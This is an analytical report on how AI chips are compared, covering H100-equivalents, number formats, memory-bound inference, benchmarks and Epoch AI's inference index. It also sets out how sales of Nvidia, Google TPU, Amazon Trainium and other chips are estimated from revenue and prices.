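The best precision for comparing chips depends on whether developers train models in 4-bit arithmetic. In late 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained that way. OpenAI had used a 4-bit format for its open model GPT-OSS, but mixed it with longer formats, so the training still had to run on the 8-bit circuits. Nvidia's researchers had trained a model with 12 billion parameters in a new 4-bit format, with little loss of quality compared with 8 bits. That model is tiny compared with those of leading developers, and the experts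 IFP interviewed were unsure whether pure 4-bit training would work for those developers. Eight bits was therefore a sensible common standard then. If 4-bit training spreads, H100e totals based on 8-bit performance will increasingly understate what Nvidia's newer chips can do.

The precision at which chips are rated can strongly affect a policy argument. IFP compared how much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 the United States and China would each have if no American chips reached China, legally or by smuggling. The United States would have 21 times as much as China with Blackwell chips rated at 8 bits, and 49 times as much with the same chips rated at 4 bits.

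### Total processing performance

American export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by bit width, rather than by speed in a single format. At 8 bits, TPP is eight times the dense rate, so it gives the same ratios between chips as H100e. An H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368, an H200 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and a GB200 scores 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. Dividing these by the H100's 15,832 gives 0.15, 1.00 and 2.53. The GB200 also scores 40,000 at 4 bits, because its speed doubles when the bit width halves.

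The two measures diverge for chips that don't follow the doubling rule. The next table uses the format in which each chip scores highest.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | TPP relative to the H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TPU v4 | 275 × 16 | 4,400 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 5,000 × 8 or 10,000 × 4 | 40,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
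| GB300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 3.79 | 2.53 |

The TPU v4 has almost twice the H20's TPP but is worth slightly fewer H100e. The GB300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so it has 50% more TPP than the GB200, even though both are worth the same H100e.

IFP argues that TPP can mislead when it is used to compare chips of different generations, because it counts a 4-bit operation as exactly half an 8-bit operation. The 20,000 points that 4-bit arithmetic adds to the GB300's score are worth nothing to a developer who can't use it. TPP also understates the GB300's advantage for developers who can, since it rates the chip at 3.8 times an H100 when it would finish the same number of operations 7.6 times as fast.

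A data center would reach the 12 million TPP limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access with 300 GB300s if they are rated at 8 bits, but with only 200 if they are rated at 4 bits.

### Chips with uncertain specifications

Nvidia and Google publish detailed ratings for their chips. For China's leading chips, analysts rely on press reports and presentation slides, and they sometimes have to infer the 8-bit rate used in the formula.

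Huawei's Ascend 910B comes in several versions, with published 16-bit rates from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s. The usual figure is 320. Its 8-bit rates are twice as high, so one 910B equals 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. Epoch AI's simulation over the whole range gives about 0.35. The investment research firm Bernstein puts the chip's TPP at 5,120, which corresponds to the usual 320 TFLOP/s and a ratio of 0.32.

The newer Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit rating. Its reported 16-bit rate is 780 to 800 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes that the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the 910B does, and uses a range of about 1,500 to 1,600 TOP/s. IFP calculates that an H200 has about 32% more processing power than a 910C, which implies a rate of about 1,500 TOP/s for the 910C, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

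The assumption is reasonable, but the TPU v4 shows that doubling isn't guaranteed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 600,000 910Cs in 2025, equivalent to 460,000 H100e. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, that figure would fall to about 240,000. This would cut Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 H100e for all Huawei's AI chips that year by roughly 40%, but would cut a world total of more than 10 million by only about 2%. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing chips at 16 bits, where the 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100.

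Published figures for the Siyuan 590, made by the Beijing company Cambricon, contradict one another:

| Reported figure for the Siyuan 590 | Implied 8-bit rate | H100e per chip | 2025 sales in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 80% of an A100 | about 500 | 0.25 | 28,000 |
| 512 TOP/s at INT8 | 512 | 0.26 | 29,000 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 562 | 0.28 | 31,000 |
| 345 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 690, if the rate doubles | 0.35 | 38,000 |

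The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 110,000 chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI assumes 512 TOP/s at 8 bits, which fits reports that the chip has 80% of an A100's performance. The 16-bit figure of 345 TFLOP/s appears on a slide reportedly from a keynote by Cambricon's co-founder, Chen Yunji, so it may well be the closest of the four to an official specification. Both figures could be true only if the chip is 48% faster at 8 bits than at 16, or if they describe different versions of it. Epoch AI's ratio of 0.26 could therefore be too low by a quarter. Even then, the total for 2025 would be under 40,000 H100e, less than a tenth of what Huawei's 910Cs add.

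### Comparing two totals in H100-equivalents

When two sources list the same chip, the simplest way to check whether they converted it the same way is to divide the H100e by the number of chips in each. If the ratio for a GB300 is 2.5 in one source and 7.6 in the other, the second source used 4-bit rates. A ratio of 5 for a GB200 is ambiguous because the analyst may have used the 4-bit rate or may have divided the 8-bit rate with sparsity by the H100's dense rate. Both GB200 rates are 10,000 TFLOP/s.

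Mistakes about sparsity also appear in careful work. IFP's appendix lists an eight-chip A100 server at 5 petaFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, or 625 TFLOP/s per chip. That is twice the A100's dense 16-bit rate and equal to its dense 8-bit rate. The figure most likely assumes sparsity, while the figures for the newer servers listed beside it are dense.

Some sources publish a total rate and leave the reader to convert it, which means dividing by the H100's rate in the same number format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures the computing power of large AI clusters mainly at 16 bits, without sparsity. It lists xAI's Colossus cluster at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 TFLOP/s gives about 202,000 H100e, which agrees with the paper's count of 200,000 H100s and H200s. Dividing by the 8-bit rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s would give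 only half as many.

The H100 figure in the denominator also needs checking. An early Nvidia datasheet rounds the chip's 8-bit rate to 4,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity, or 2,000 without, and using the rounded figure lowers every ratio by 1%. Using the plug-in card version of the H100 is a more serious error. Nvidia rates that version at 3,026 TFLOP/s with sparsity, or 1,513 without, and dividing by its rate raises every ratio by 31%.

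If the ratios match and the totals still differ, the sources must be counting different chips, or the same chips at different times. One source's estimates can also change a lot between editions. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure, which lowered the total by about 0.7 million H100e. Two months earlier, a revision of its TPU model had raised the estimated number of chips by 5% and their computing power by 36%, mostly because Epoch AI now thought Google had switched to faster versions sooner. A comparison should therefore give the date each estimate was made as well as the date it describes.

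When a company doesn't explain its method, as with Meta's 600,000 "H100 equivalents", its total can't safely be added to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI considers its own conversions approximate. It expects them to be most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck, and warns that one H100e of MI300X may be more or less useful than one H100e of TPU v6e, depending on the job.

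## Why equal peak speed does not mean equal usefulness

Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, but it reads its memory 43% faster than the H100 (4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35), and some work depends almost entirely on memory speed. The amount of calculation a chip does with each number it reads varies widely between jobs.

### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates how fast a particular job can run on a particular chip. It needs one number for the job, the operations it does per byte read from memory, and two for the chip:

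attainable speed = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph of speed against operations per byte, speed rises in a straight line and then flattens at the chip's peak. It flattens where operations per byte equal the peak speed divided by the memory bandwidth. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented GPUs, explains that memory limits jobs with fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic limits jobs with more.

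With 8-bit numbers, the H100's corner is at about 591 operations per byte. The H20 has a peak of only 296 TFLOP/s but reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100, so its corner is at 74 operations per byte.

Suppose each chip runs a language model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, which fits in either chip's memory. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a 1,000-token prompt, the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to every token in the prompt. At two operations per token, that makes 2,000 operations per byte read. The model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each new token, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes again and does only two operations per byte.

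| Job | Operations per byte | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 1,000-token prompt | 2,000 | 1,979 TFLOP/s (0.07 seconds) | 296 TFLOP/s (0.47 seconds) |
| Writing an answer for one user | 2 | 6.7 TFLOP/s (48 tokens per second) | 8.0 TFLOP/s (57 tokens per second) |

The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at processing the prompt, but the H20 is 19% faster at generating the answer. While generating, the H100 uses only about 0.3% of its peak computing speed. Training resembles prompt processing because the chips handle many thousands of tokens at once, so the H20's faster memory helps little.

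Companies that serve models get more out of each read by answering many users at once (batching). In this example, the H20 keeps its lead up to about 44 simultaneous users, and the H100 needs about 295 to reach its peak. Those numbers account only for reading the parameters. Each conversation also has its own cache of intermediate results, the KV cache, which the chip reads again for every new token. In long conversations, adding users therefore adds bytes to read as well as operations to do, so memory can remain the bottleneck however large the batch.

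Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years. At those rates, to stay busy, a chip must perform twice as many operations per byte loaded from memory roughly every five years.

### From one chip to a cluster

Memory capacity matters separately from memory speed. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left for users' caches, while an H20 has 26. Larger models have to be spread over several chips. Researchers at Harvard and Meta compared eight accelerator platforms in *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and calculated that hosting Meta's Llama-3.1-70B takes from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on the platform. The high figure reflects chips like the one from the American company Groq, which has extremely fast memory but only 0.23 gigabytes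 of it.

Extra memory can improve performance by more than a chip's listed speed suggests. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 have equal 8-bit speeds, but the GB300 has more memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed. It costs about 1.2 times as much per hour to own and run, so the 4-bit speed alone would give it about 1.25 times the performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured up to 2.31 times with a large DeepSeek model. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to memory, which let the GB300 rack divide the model among its chips in a way that would not fit on the GB200 rack. The 2.31 is the best result across many settings, so a typical gain would be smaller.

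Chips that share a model have to exchange intermediate results, and they may sit idle while they wait. Golden and colleagues modelled this for Llama-3.1-70B with a very long prompt. If communication took no time, Groq's chips would offer one of the best combinations of speed and energy use for generating text. With realistic communication times they would not, because the model needs so many of them.

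The effect of software is harder to quantify. When Golden and colleagues switched off the latest software optimizations on an H100, the time per token rose by up to 2.14 times. Less common chips can be difficult to use at all. Getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq hardware took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. Rental prices may reflect some of these software differences. AMD's MI300X beats the H100 on 8-bit speed (by 32%), memory bandwidth (58%) and memory capacity (140%), yet SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100* lists it at $1.16 an hour, compared with $1.55 for the H100. Per H100-equivalent, the MI300X rents for a little over half the price.

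Failures matter most in training, where thousands of chips work in step and one broken part can stop them all. If each chip failed on average once in ten years, a run on 10,000 chips would be interrupted almost three times a day. Each time, the developer has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) concluded that nobody was yet running the largest training jobs on Nvidia's GB200 racks, because of reliability problems and immature software. Each GPU in those racks counted as 2.5 H100s by peak speed. In practice, the GB200 needed to be at least 1.6 times as fast as the H100 to justify its higher cost.

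### Utilization

For training, analysts usually calculate utilization, the share of peak speed achieved, from the model's side, as "model FLOP utilization" (MFU):

utilization = operations the model requires ÷ (number of chips × peak rate × time)

SemiAnalysis measured utilization on H100s training a copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. With 16-bit numbers, utilization rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December. With 8-bit numbers, it rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. The hardware stayed the same, so the gains came from software.

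The 8-bit method was faster even though it reached a lower percentage of its peak speed. At the end of the year, the 16-bit method ran at 54% of its peak, or about 534 TFLOP/s, and the 8-bit method ran at 39.5% of its peak, or about 782 TFLOP/s. Switching to 8 bits doubled the rated speed but increased the real speed by only 46%. A utilization figure therefore means little without its number format, and applying a 16-bit percentage to an 8-bit peak would overstate the work done.

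"Utilization" can also mean other things. Golden and colleagues note that Nvidia's monitoring tools report how busy the chip's processor cores are, while Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, reports how much arithmetic the chip is doing. A core can be busy without doing much arithmetic. Power readings give a rough idea of how jobs differ. In the same tests, accelerators drew 75–100% of their rated power while processing prompts, but Nvidia's GPUs drew only about 50–60% while generating answers.

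Comparable public utilization figures for Trainium or Huawei's chips are hard to find. Analysts must assume a utilization rate to convert a fleet's peak speed into training compute, and they often have to base it on Nvidia's hardware.

### What the benchmarks measure

Golden and colleagues compared eight platforms: Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's first Gaudi chip, and systems from Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. They had physical access to most of them. When running a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and handling only a few requests at once, Cerebras took 23% as long per token as the H100, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%.

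Those results show that peak speed is a poor guide to response time, but they are not chip-for-chip comparisons. The Cerebras wafer was only 4.4 times as fast as the H100, although the paper's table lists its peak as about 63 times higher. That table seems to mix number formats. For Groq and SambaNova, the researchers timed the companies' online services, which could use many chips per request. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of at least 35 Groq chips.

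The ranking also depended on batch size, the number of requests a chip handles together. In the paper's calculations for Llama-3.1-70B, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches, but the H100, MI300X, TPU v5e and SambaNova's chip became competitive as batches grew. The paper leaves out Blackwell GPUs, Trainium and TPUs newer than the v5e, so it covers none of the chips that dominate current sales.

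SemiAnalysis keeps a more current comparison called InferenceX, previously InferenceMAX. It runs open models on real hardware and repeats a test when the software or settings change. *About InferenceX* lists Nvidia chips from the A100 to Vera Rubin, three AMD chips, Google's TPU v7 and OpenAI's Jalapeño. All four companies are also named supporters of the project, which is a conflict of interest, but SemiAnalysis publishes the code and logs so that anyone with the hardware can repeat a test.

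InferenceX plots tokens per second per user against tokens per second per chip. Larger batches raise the speed per chip but usually lower the speed per user, so a fair comparison holds one of them constant. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compares chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at 75 tokens per second per user. In tests from June 2026, Nvidia's B200 produced 255 tokens per second per GPU, the B300 produced 247 and AMD's MI355X produced 91. AMD rates the MI355X as slightly faster than the B200 in both 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, yet it produced 64% fewer tokens per second.

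Software probably explains some of that difference, since each chip ran with whichever program suited it best. The B300 result also suggests that software matters. The B300 has more memory than the B200 and is faster at 4 bits, but it was 3% behind while running a different program. It was ahead at 100 tokens per second per user.

These tests used single questions of about 8,000 tokens. Many current workloads are "agentic": a model carries out a long task in many steps, using tools and rereading its earlier work. In August, Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and colleagues (2026) announced AgentX, a test for such workloads. It replays the structure of recorded coding sessions, including pauses and subtasks, with synthetic text in place of the original. More than 95% of the input in these sessions is already in a cache, so much of the work shifts from arithmetic to memory.

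InferenceX doesn't list Trainium, Huawei's Ascend chips or the H20. When InferenceX was first released, SemiAnalysis planned to add TPUs and Trainium within two months, but so far only the TPU has appeared.

The main public comparison for training is MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Companies submit their own results and choose which tests to enter. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists the largest entries in the latest round as 10,240 Nvidia GB300s, 8,192 Google TPU v7s and 1,024 Nvidia Rubin GPUs. AMD's largest entry used 128 MI355Xs. Hardwareluxx could not compare the biggest clusters because they had not all run the same tests. It found only one clean three-way comparison, a small job on eight chips. Its list of the largest entries includes none from Amazon or Huawei.

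The round is more informative about software. On unchanged hardware, AMD's results improved by about 20% and Nvidia's by 20–85%, depending on the model. Two chips with equal results in one round could easily differ in the next.

Manufacturers' own comparisons need more caution. AMD claims its new MI455X processes up to 30% more tokens per second than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* points out that AMD compared its own laboratory result with one Nvidia had already published, in a test where all requests are available at the start and response time doesn't matter.

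### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI) estimates how many agentic requests a chip can serve at the same time. It accounts for memory and links without needing a benchmark result for every chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index on 9 November.

In the reference workload, a model has 262,000 tokens of context already in its cache and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The estimate depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, the speed of links between chips, and support for shorter number formats. The workload determines how much each specification counts, so a different mix of cached and new tokens would produce different ratios. For example, a job with short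 prompts and long answers would need far less memory for caches.

Blackwell gains most when chips are compared by inference capacity instead of peak speed. A GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H200 but 8 times its inference capacity under the index. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips had about half of the world's peak computing power and 73% of its agentic inference capacity. The share of all other chips combined therefore falls from about half to 27%, though individual chips may not fall equally. The TPU v7 alone has about 14%. The H20 has fast memory, so it would probably rank much closer to the H100 than it does at 0.15 H100e, but this is an inference from the roofline, not a published score.

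The growth rate also depends on the measure used. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published on 18 November, compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with those sold by the same quarter of 2025. Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The range reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies had sold.

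That range does not cover errors in the index itself, which could be larger. In a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If every chip falls short by half, the growth rate is unaffected. The worst case for Epoch AI's finding is that only the B300 and GB300 fall short by that much. They account for about 47% of the mid-2026 total and had barely begun shipping a year earlier, so halving their contribution would reduce the growth in inference capacity to about 3.5-fold, which is still faster than the growth in peak compute.

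Growth in total inference capacity is likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year before, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. By the index's measure, Nvidia's next GPU, the VR200, has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, while the GB300 has eight times that of an H200.

Even the eightfold figure depends on how quickly users expect answers. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks can support up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s. A GB300 uses more power than an H200, so the gain per chip would be larger. Nvidia's figure is for the most demanding service level in a benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis, where the target is 180 tokens per second for each agent. Older chips can serve few agents that fast, which makes the ratio very large.

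### Choosing a unit

Critics of comparing chips by peak speed have a strong case. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that real workloads almost never reach peak speed, and argues that buyers need tests to check manufacturers' claims. Google sells access to its own TPUs, so it has an interest in comparisons that go beyond Nvidia's datasheets, but the MI355X result alone shows that chips with nearly equal ratings can differ almost threefold in output.

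Peak speed remains useful mainly because it is public for most chips and stays the same when software changes. Benchmark scores would be an awkward unit for a historical series because a chip's score could rise by half in a year through software changes alone, and Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s could not be counted until someone tested them. Peak speed is also a reasonable but rough guide to training performance, as the H100's rise from 34% to 54% utilization shows.

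H100-equivalents therefore suit questions about training capacity and how total computing power has changed over several years. Estimating what a particular cluster can train also requires a utilization figure for the same number format. The IPI is better for estimating how many AI agents the world's chips could serve, provided the agents work with long contexts. A company choosing between chips should ignore both and measure tokens per dollar on its own model, at the response speed its customers expect.

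Export controls rely on datasheet figures because officials must be able to check the limits before a sale. Under a limit on arithmetic speed alone, the H20 would count as a very weak chip, so the 2026 American rule on sales to China also limits memory bandwidth. Epoch AI also estimates the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped, by multiplying each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. The main difficulty is separating the H100 from the H200, because Nvidia's accounts combine their sales and Epoch AI has to estimate when customers moved from one to the other.

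## Estimating chip sales from revenue, prices and production

Nvidia and Broadcom report revenue every quarter but rarely say how many AI chips they sold, so Epoch AI estimates most chip sales by dividing revenue by price. For each quarter, it needs the revenue from AI chips, each model's share of that revenue and each model's average price. Company accounts contain, at best, only the first of these, so Epoch AI works out the others from earnings calls, press reports and analysts' estimates. The methods and prices described here date from July 2026, and Epoch AI last updated the sales figures on 24 November.

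### Nvidia's revenue and prices

Nvidia's compute revenue, the part of its data center revenue that includes GPU sales, rose from an estimated $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. It totaled $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, through October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this money came from hardware, since software and cloud services brought in only about $2 billion in 2024.

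In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about 13% of its compute revenue, so the total was roughly $35 billion. The company also said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, or about $24 billion. At $37,000 each, that would be about 650,000 Blackwell GPUs. The estimate rises to 730,000 at a price of $33,000 and falls to 570,000 at $42,000.

Prices are hard to determine because large buyers negotiate privately and Nvidia sells both single GPUs and complete systems. In one cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s sold for about 38% more than the GPUs alone. Nvidia probably receives little of that premium, since Dell, Supermicro and others assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this part of the business rather than modeling it separately.

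The best evidence for Blackwell prices is the price of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue rather than compute revenue, so Epoch AI uses $33,000–42,000 per GPU. Epoch AI also estimated the price from production costs. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 75% for the whole company. A margin of 75–80% implies a price of about $26,000–32,000. Epoch AI trusts this method less because Nvidia doesn't publish margins for individual chips.

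| Chip | Epoch AI's price range | Approximate price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $38,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $31,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $26,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $82,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $15,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $17,000 |

The last column, which divides the middle of each price range by the chip's conversion ratio, shows why the split between generations matters. Suppose Epoch AI attributed $1 billion of 2024 revenue to Hopper when customers had spent it on GB200s. The true number of chips would be about 27,000 instead of 35,000, but their computing power would be about 68,000 H100e, nearly twice the estimate.

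### Nvidia's own count

In October 2025 Jensen Huang gave totals for both generations, excluding China, which Epoch AI compares with its own.

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (packages) | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell gap, because Huang's slide showed six million dies and 2.54 million packages would contain about five million. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or that its Blackwell prices are too high. It priced every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but some customers bought cheaper versions. It may also have overestimated the share of the more expensive GB300.

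Misassigned revenue could explain almost half the gap, since the 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8 billion, enough to buy roughly 200,000 Blackwells. The model attributes about $100 billion to Blackwell, at an average of $39,000 per GPU. Overestimated prices could explain the whole gap, but the average for three million GPUs would have to be $33,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200. Some combination of the two errors seems more likely.

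Another Nvidia statement suggests that the model undercounts Blackwells. Epoch AI reads it as saying that hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of the 72-GPU racks a week by April 2025. At that pace, they would install about 930,000 GPUs in a full quarter. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table puts Nvidia's Blackwell shipments at about 650,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and 890,000 in the third.

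The Hopper result looks better, but it is weak evidence for the model because Epoch AI used Nvidia's count in setting the prices. Huang said four million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which would mean 4.2 million GPUs at $30,000 each, but five million at $25,000, too many to round down to four million. The extra revenue may come from servers, software, or the L40, a cheaper data center GPU that Epoch AI doesn't count separately.

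Epoch AI has also adjusted its prices once to keep its count close to Nvidia's. In January 2026, according to its changelog, it found a bug that had set 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is therefore a better guide than the Hopper match to how far off the method can be when no one has disclosed the sales figure.

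### Google's TPUs

Google publishes neither the number of TPUs it buys nor what it pays for them, so Epoch AI works from the accounts of Broadcom, its supplier. About $13 billion of Broadcom's AI chip revenue in fiscal 2025 came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates Google's share of that at about 90%:

$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.90 ≈ $12 billion

The 90% is the least certain of these numbers. The evidence is better for 2024, when Broadcom's other main customer for custom chips was Meta. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it had paid Broadcom $987 million that year. Subtracting that leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75% in 2025. If its spending on TPUs rose equally fast, that spending reached $12–13 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

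To find the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up what it costs Broadcom to have one made: the logic die, the memory, the packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. It then applies Broadcom's gross margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make. Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom earns a margin of 50–65%, which would mean Google pays between $3,500 and $5,000 per chip. The evidence on margins comes mostly from remarks on earnings calls. In early 2024 Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75%. During 2025 Broadcom said they earned less than that, and UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45–50%.

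The next table shows how many of each version $12 billion would buy at Epoch AI's median prices.

| Version | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Price per H100e | Chips for $12 billion | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | $13,600 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | $12,900 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | $4,400 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
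| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | $5,200 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

With what it spent in 2025, Google could have bought 2.9 million v6e chips or one million v7s. The two purchases would differ by less than 20% in H100e, because a v7 costs 2.9 times as much as a v6e and is about 2.5 times as fast. Larger dies and more memory make the v7 expensive, and the larger dies also account for much of its extra speed. An analyst who didn't know how Google had divided its order between the two versions could therefore estimate the computing power fairly well but not the number of chips.

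A dollar spent on the older v5e or v5p buys about a third as much rated speed as a dollar spent on the v6e. Epoch AI assumed faster switches to new versions in its January 2026 revision, so its estimate of TPU computing power rose far more than its estimate of the number of chips.

Epoch AI has little public evidence for the timing of these switches, so it relies on conversations with experts and on its understanding that Broadcom usually switches production quickly from one version to the next. In its January table, Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 2.35 million TPUs between January and early November 2025, 87% of them v6e, totaling 2.2 million H100e.

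Sources also disagree on the v7's price. One semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, another analyst put it at $13,000, and The Information reported $12,000. The same spending would have bought 50% more v7s at $8,000 than at $12,000.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is getting harder to estimate as Broadcom takes on more customers. HSBC expected it to fall to 78% in 2026. CRN reported that Broadcom has since started shipping OpenAI's first chip. In June, Tan said that two other customers would receive their first shipments in late 2026 and that Meta would receive chips from a new order in the second half of 2027 (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). Broadcom has also begun selling TPUs directly to outside companies such as Anthropic, so TPU sales no longer equal Google's purchases.

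### Amazon and the Trainium2 correction

Amazon designs its own chips and mostly rents them out or uses them itself, so they have no supplier whose revenue is as informative as Broadcom's. In January 2026 You and colleagues assumed that the 1.3 million Trainium2s they had estimated for the two Project Rainier campuses were about half of the total, which gave a plausible range of two to three million and a central estimate of 2.5 million. Epoch AI wrote in a note in that month's table that it was relatively confident the total was above two million. In February Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

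Both assumptions turned out to be wrong. You and colleagues had treated Amazon's plan for a million chips at the Indiana campus by the end of 2025 as support for their count. Epoch AI later estimated that about 714,000 were online there in late December, with another 320,000 in Mississippi. Together the two sites had just over a million chips, or 74% of Amazon's total rather than the assumed half. The share was the larger mistake, since correcting it alone would have lowered the first estimate to about 1.8 million, compared with about 2.1 million from correcting only the number of chips at the two sites.

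Some of the evidence available in January already suggested a higher share. Trainium2 revenue had grown 150% in the quarter after the Rainier sites opened, which You and colleagues took to mean that the sites held more than half of Amazon's cloud fleet. SemiAnalysis described Anthropic as the only large outside user. But the research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon had deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, before Rainier opened, which suggested a lower share. Many of those chips were probably older models.

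The best earlier estimate of Trainium2 production came from the bank Morgan Stanley, which in early 2025 used the amount of TSMC packaging allocated to Amazon to forecast that 1.1–1.4 million would be made that year. You et al. thought this looked too low. Epoch AI now attributes about 300,000 Trainium2s to 2024, and adding these to the lower end of Morgan Stanley's forecast gives about 1.4 million.

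Epoch AI has since redone the data center calculation with wider ranges. It assumes that Rainier holds 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic uses 60–90% of all Trainium2s. The result is 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of this interval because it requires both shares to be close to their upper limits.

Amazon's disclosure doesn't show how many other chips the company has. Estimates of its older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips from 2024 range from about 200,000 to a million. Each has roughly 30% of a Trainium2's speed, so even a million would provide only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 because it had too little information on how many Amazon had received.

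### AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

AMD reports revenue from AI GPUs and ordinary server processors together in one data center segment. Epoch AI knows that GPU revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and $1 billion in that year's second quarter, and estimates the other quarters from product launches and executives' comments. For the third quarter of 2025, it gives two ranges for the GPU share of the segment's $4.34 billion revenue, 35–50% and 40–53%. AMD's GPU prices range from $10,000–15,000 for an MI300X to $25,000–30,000 for an MI355X.

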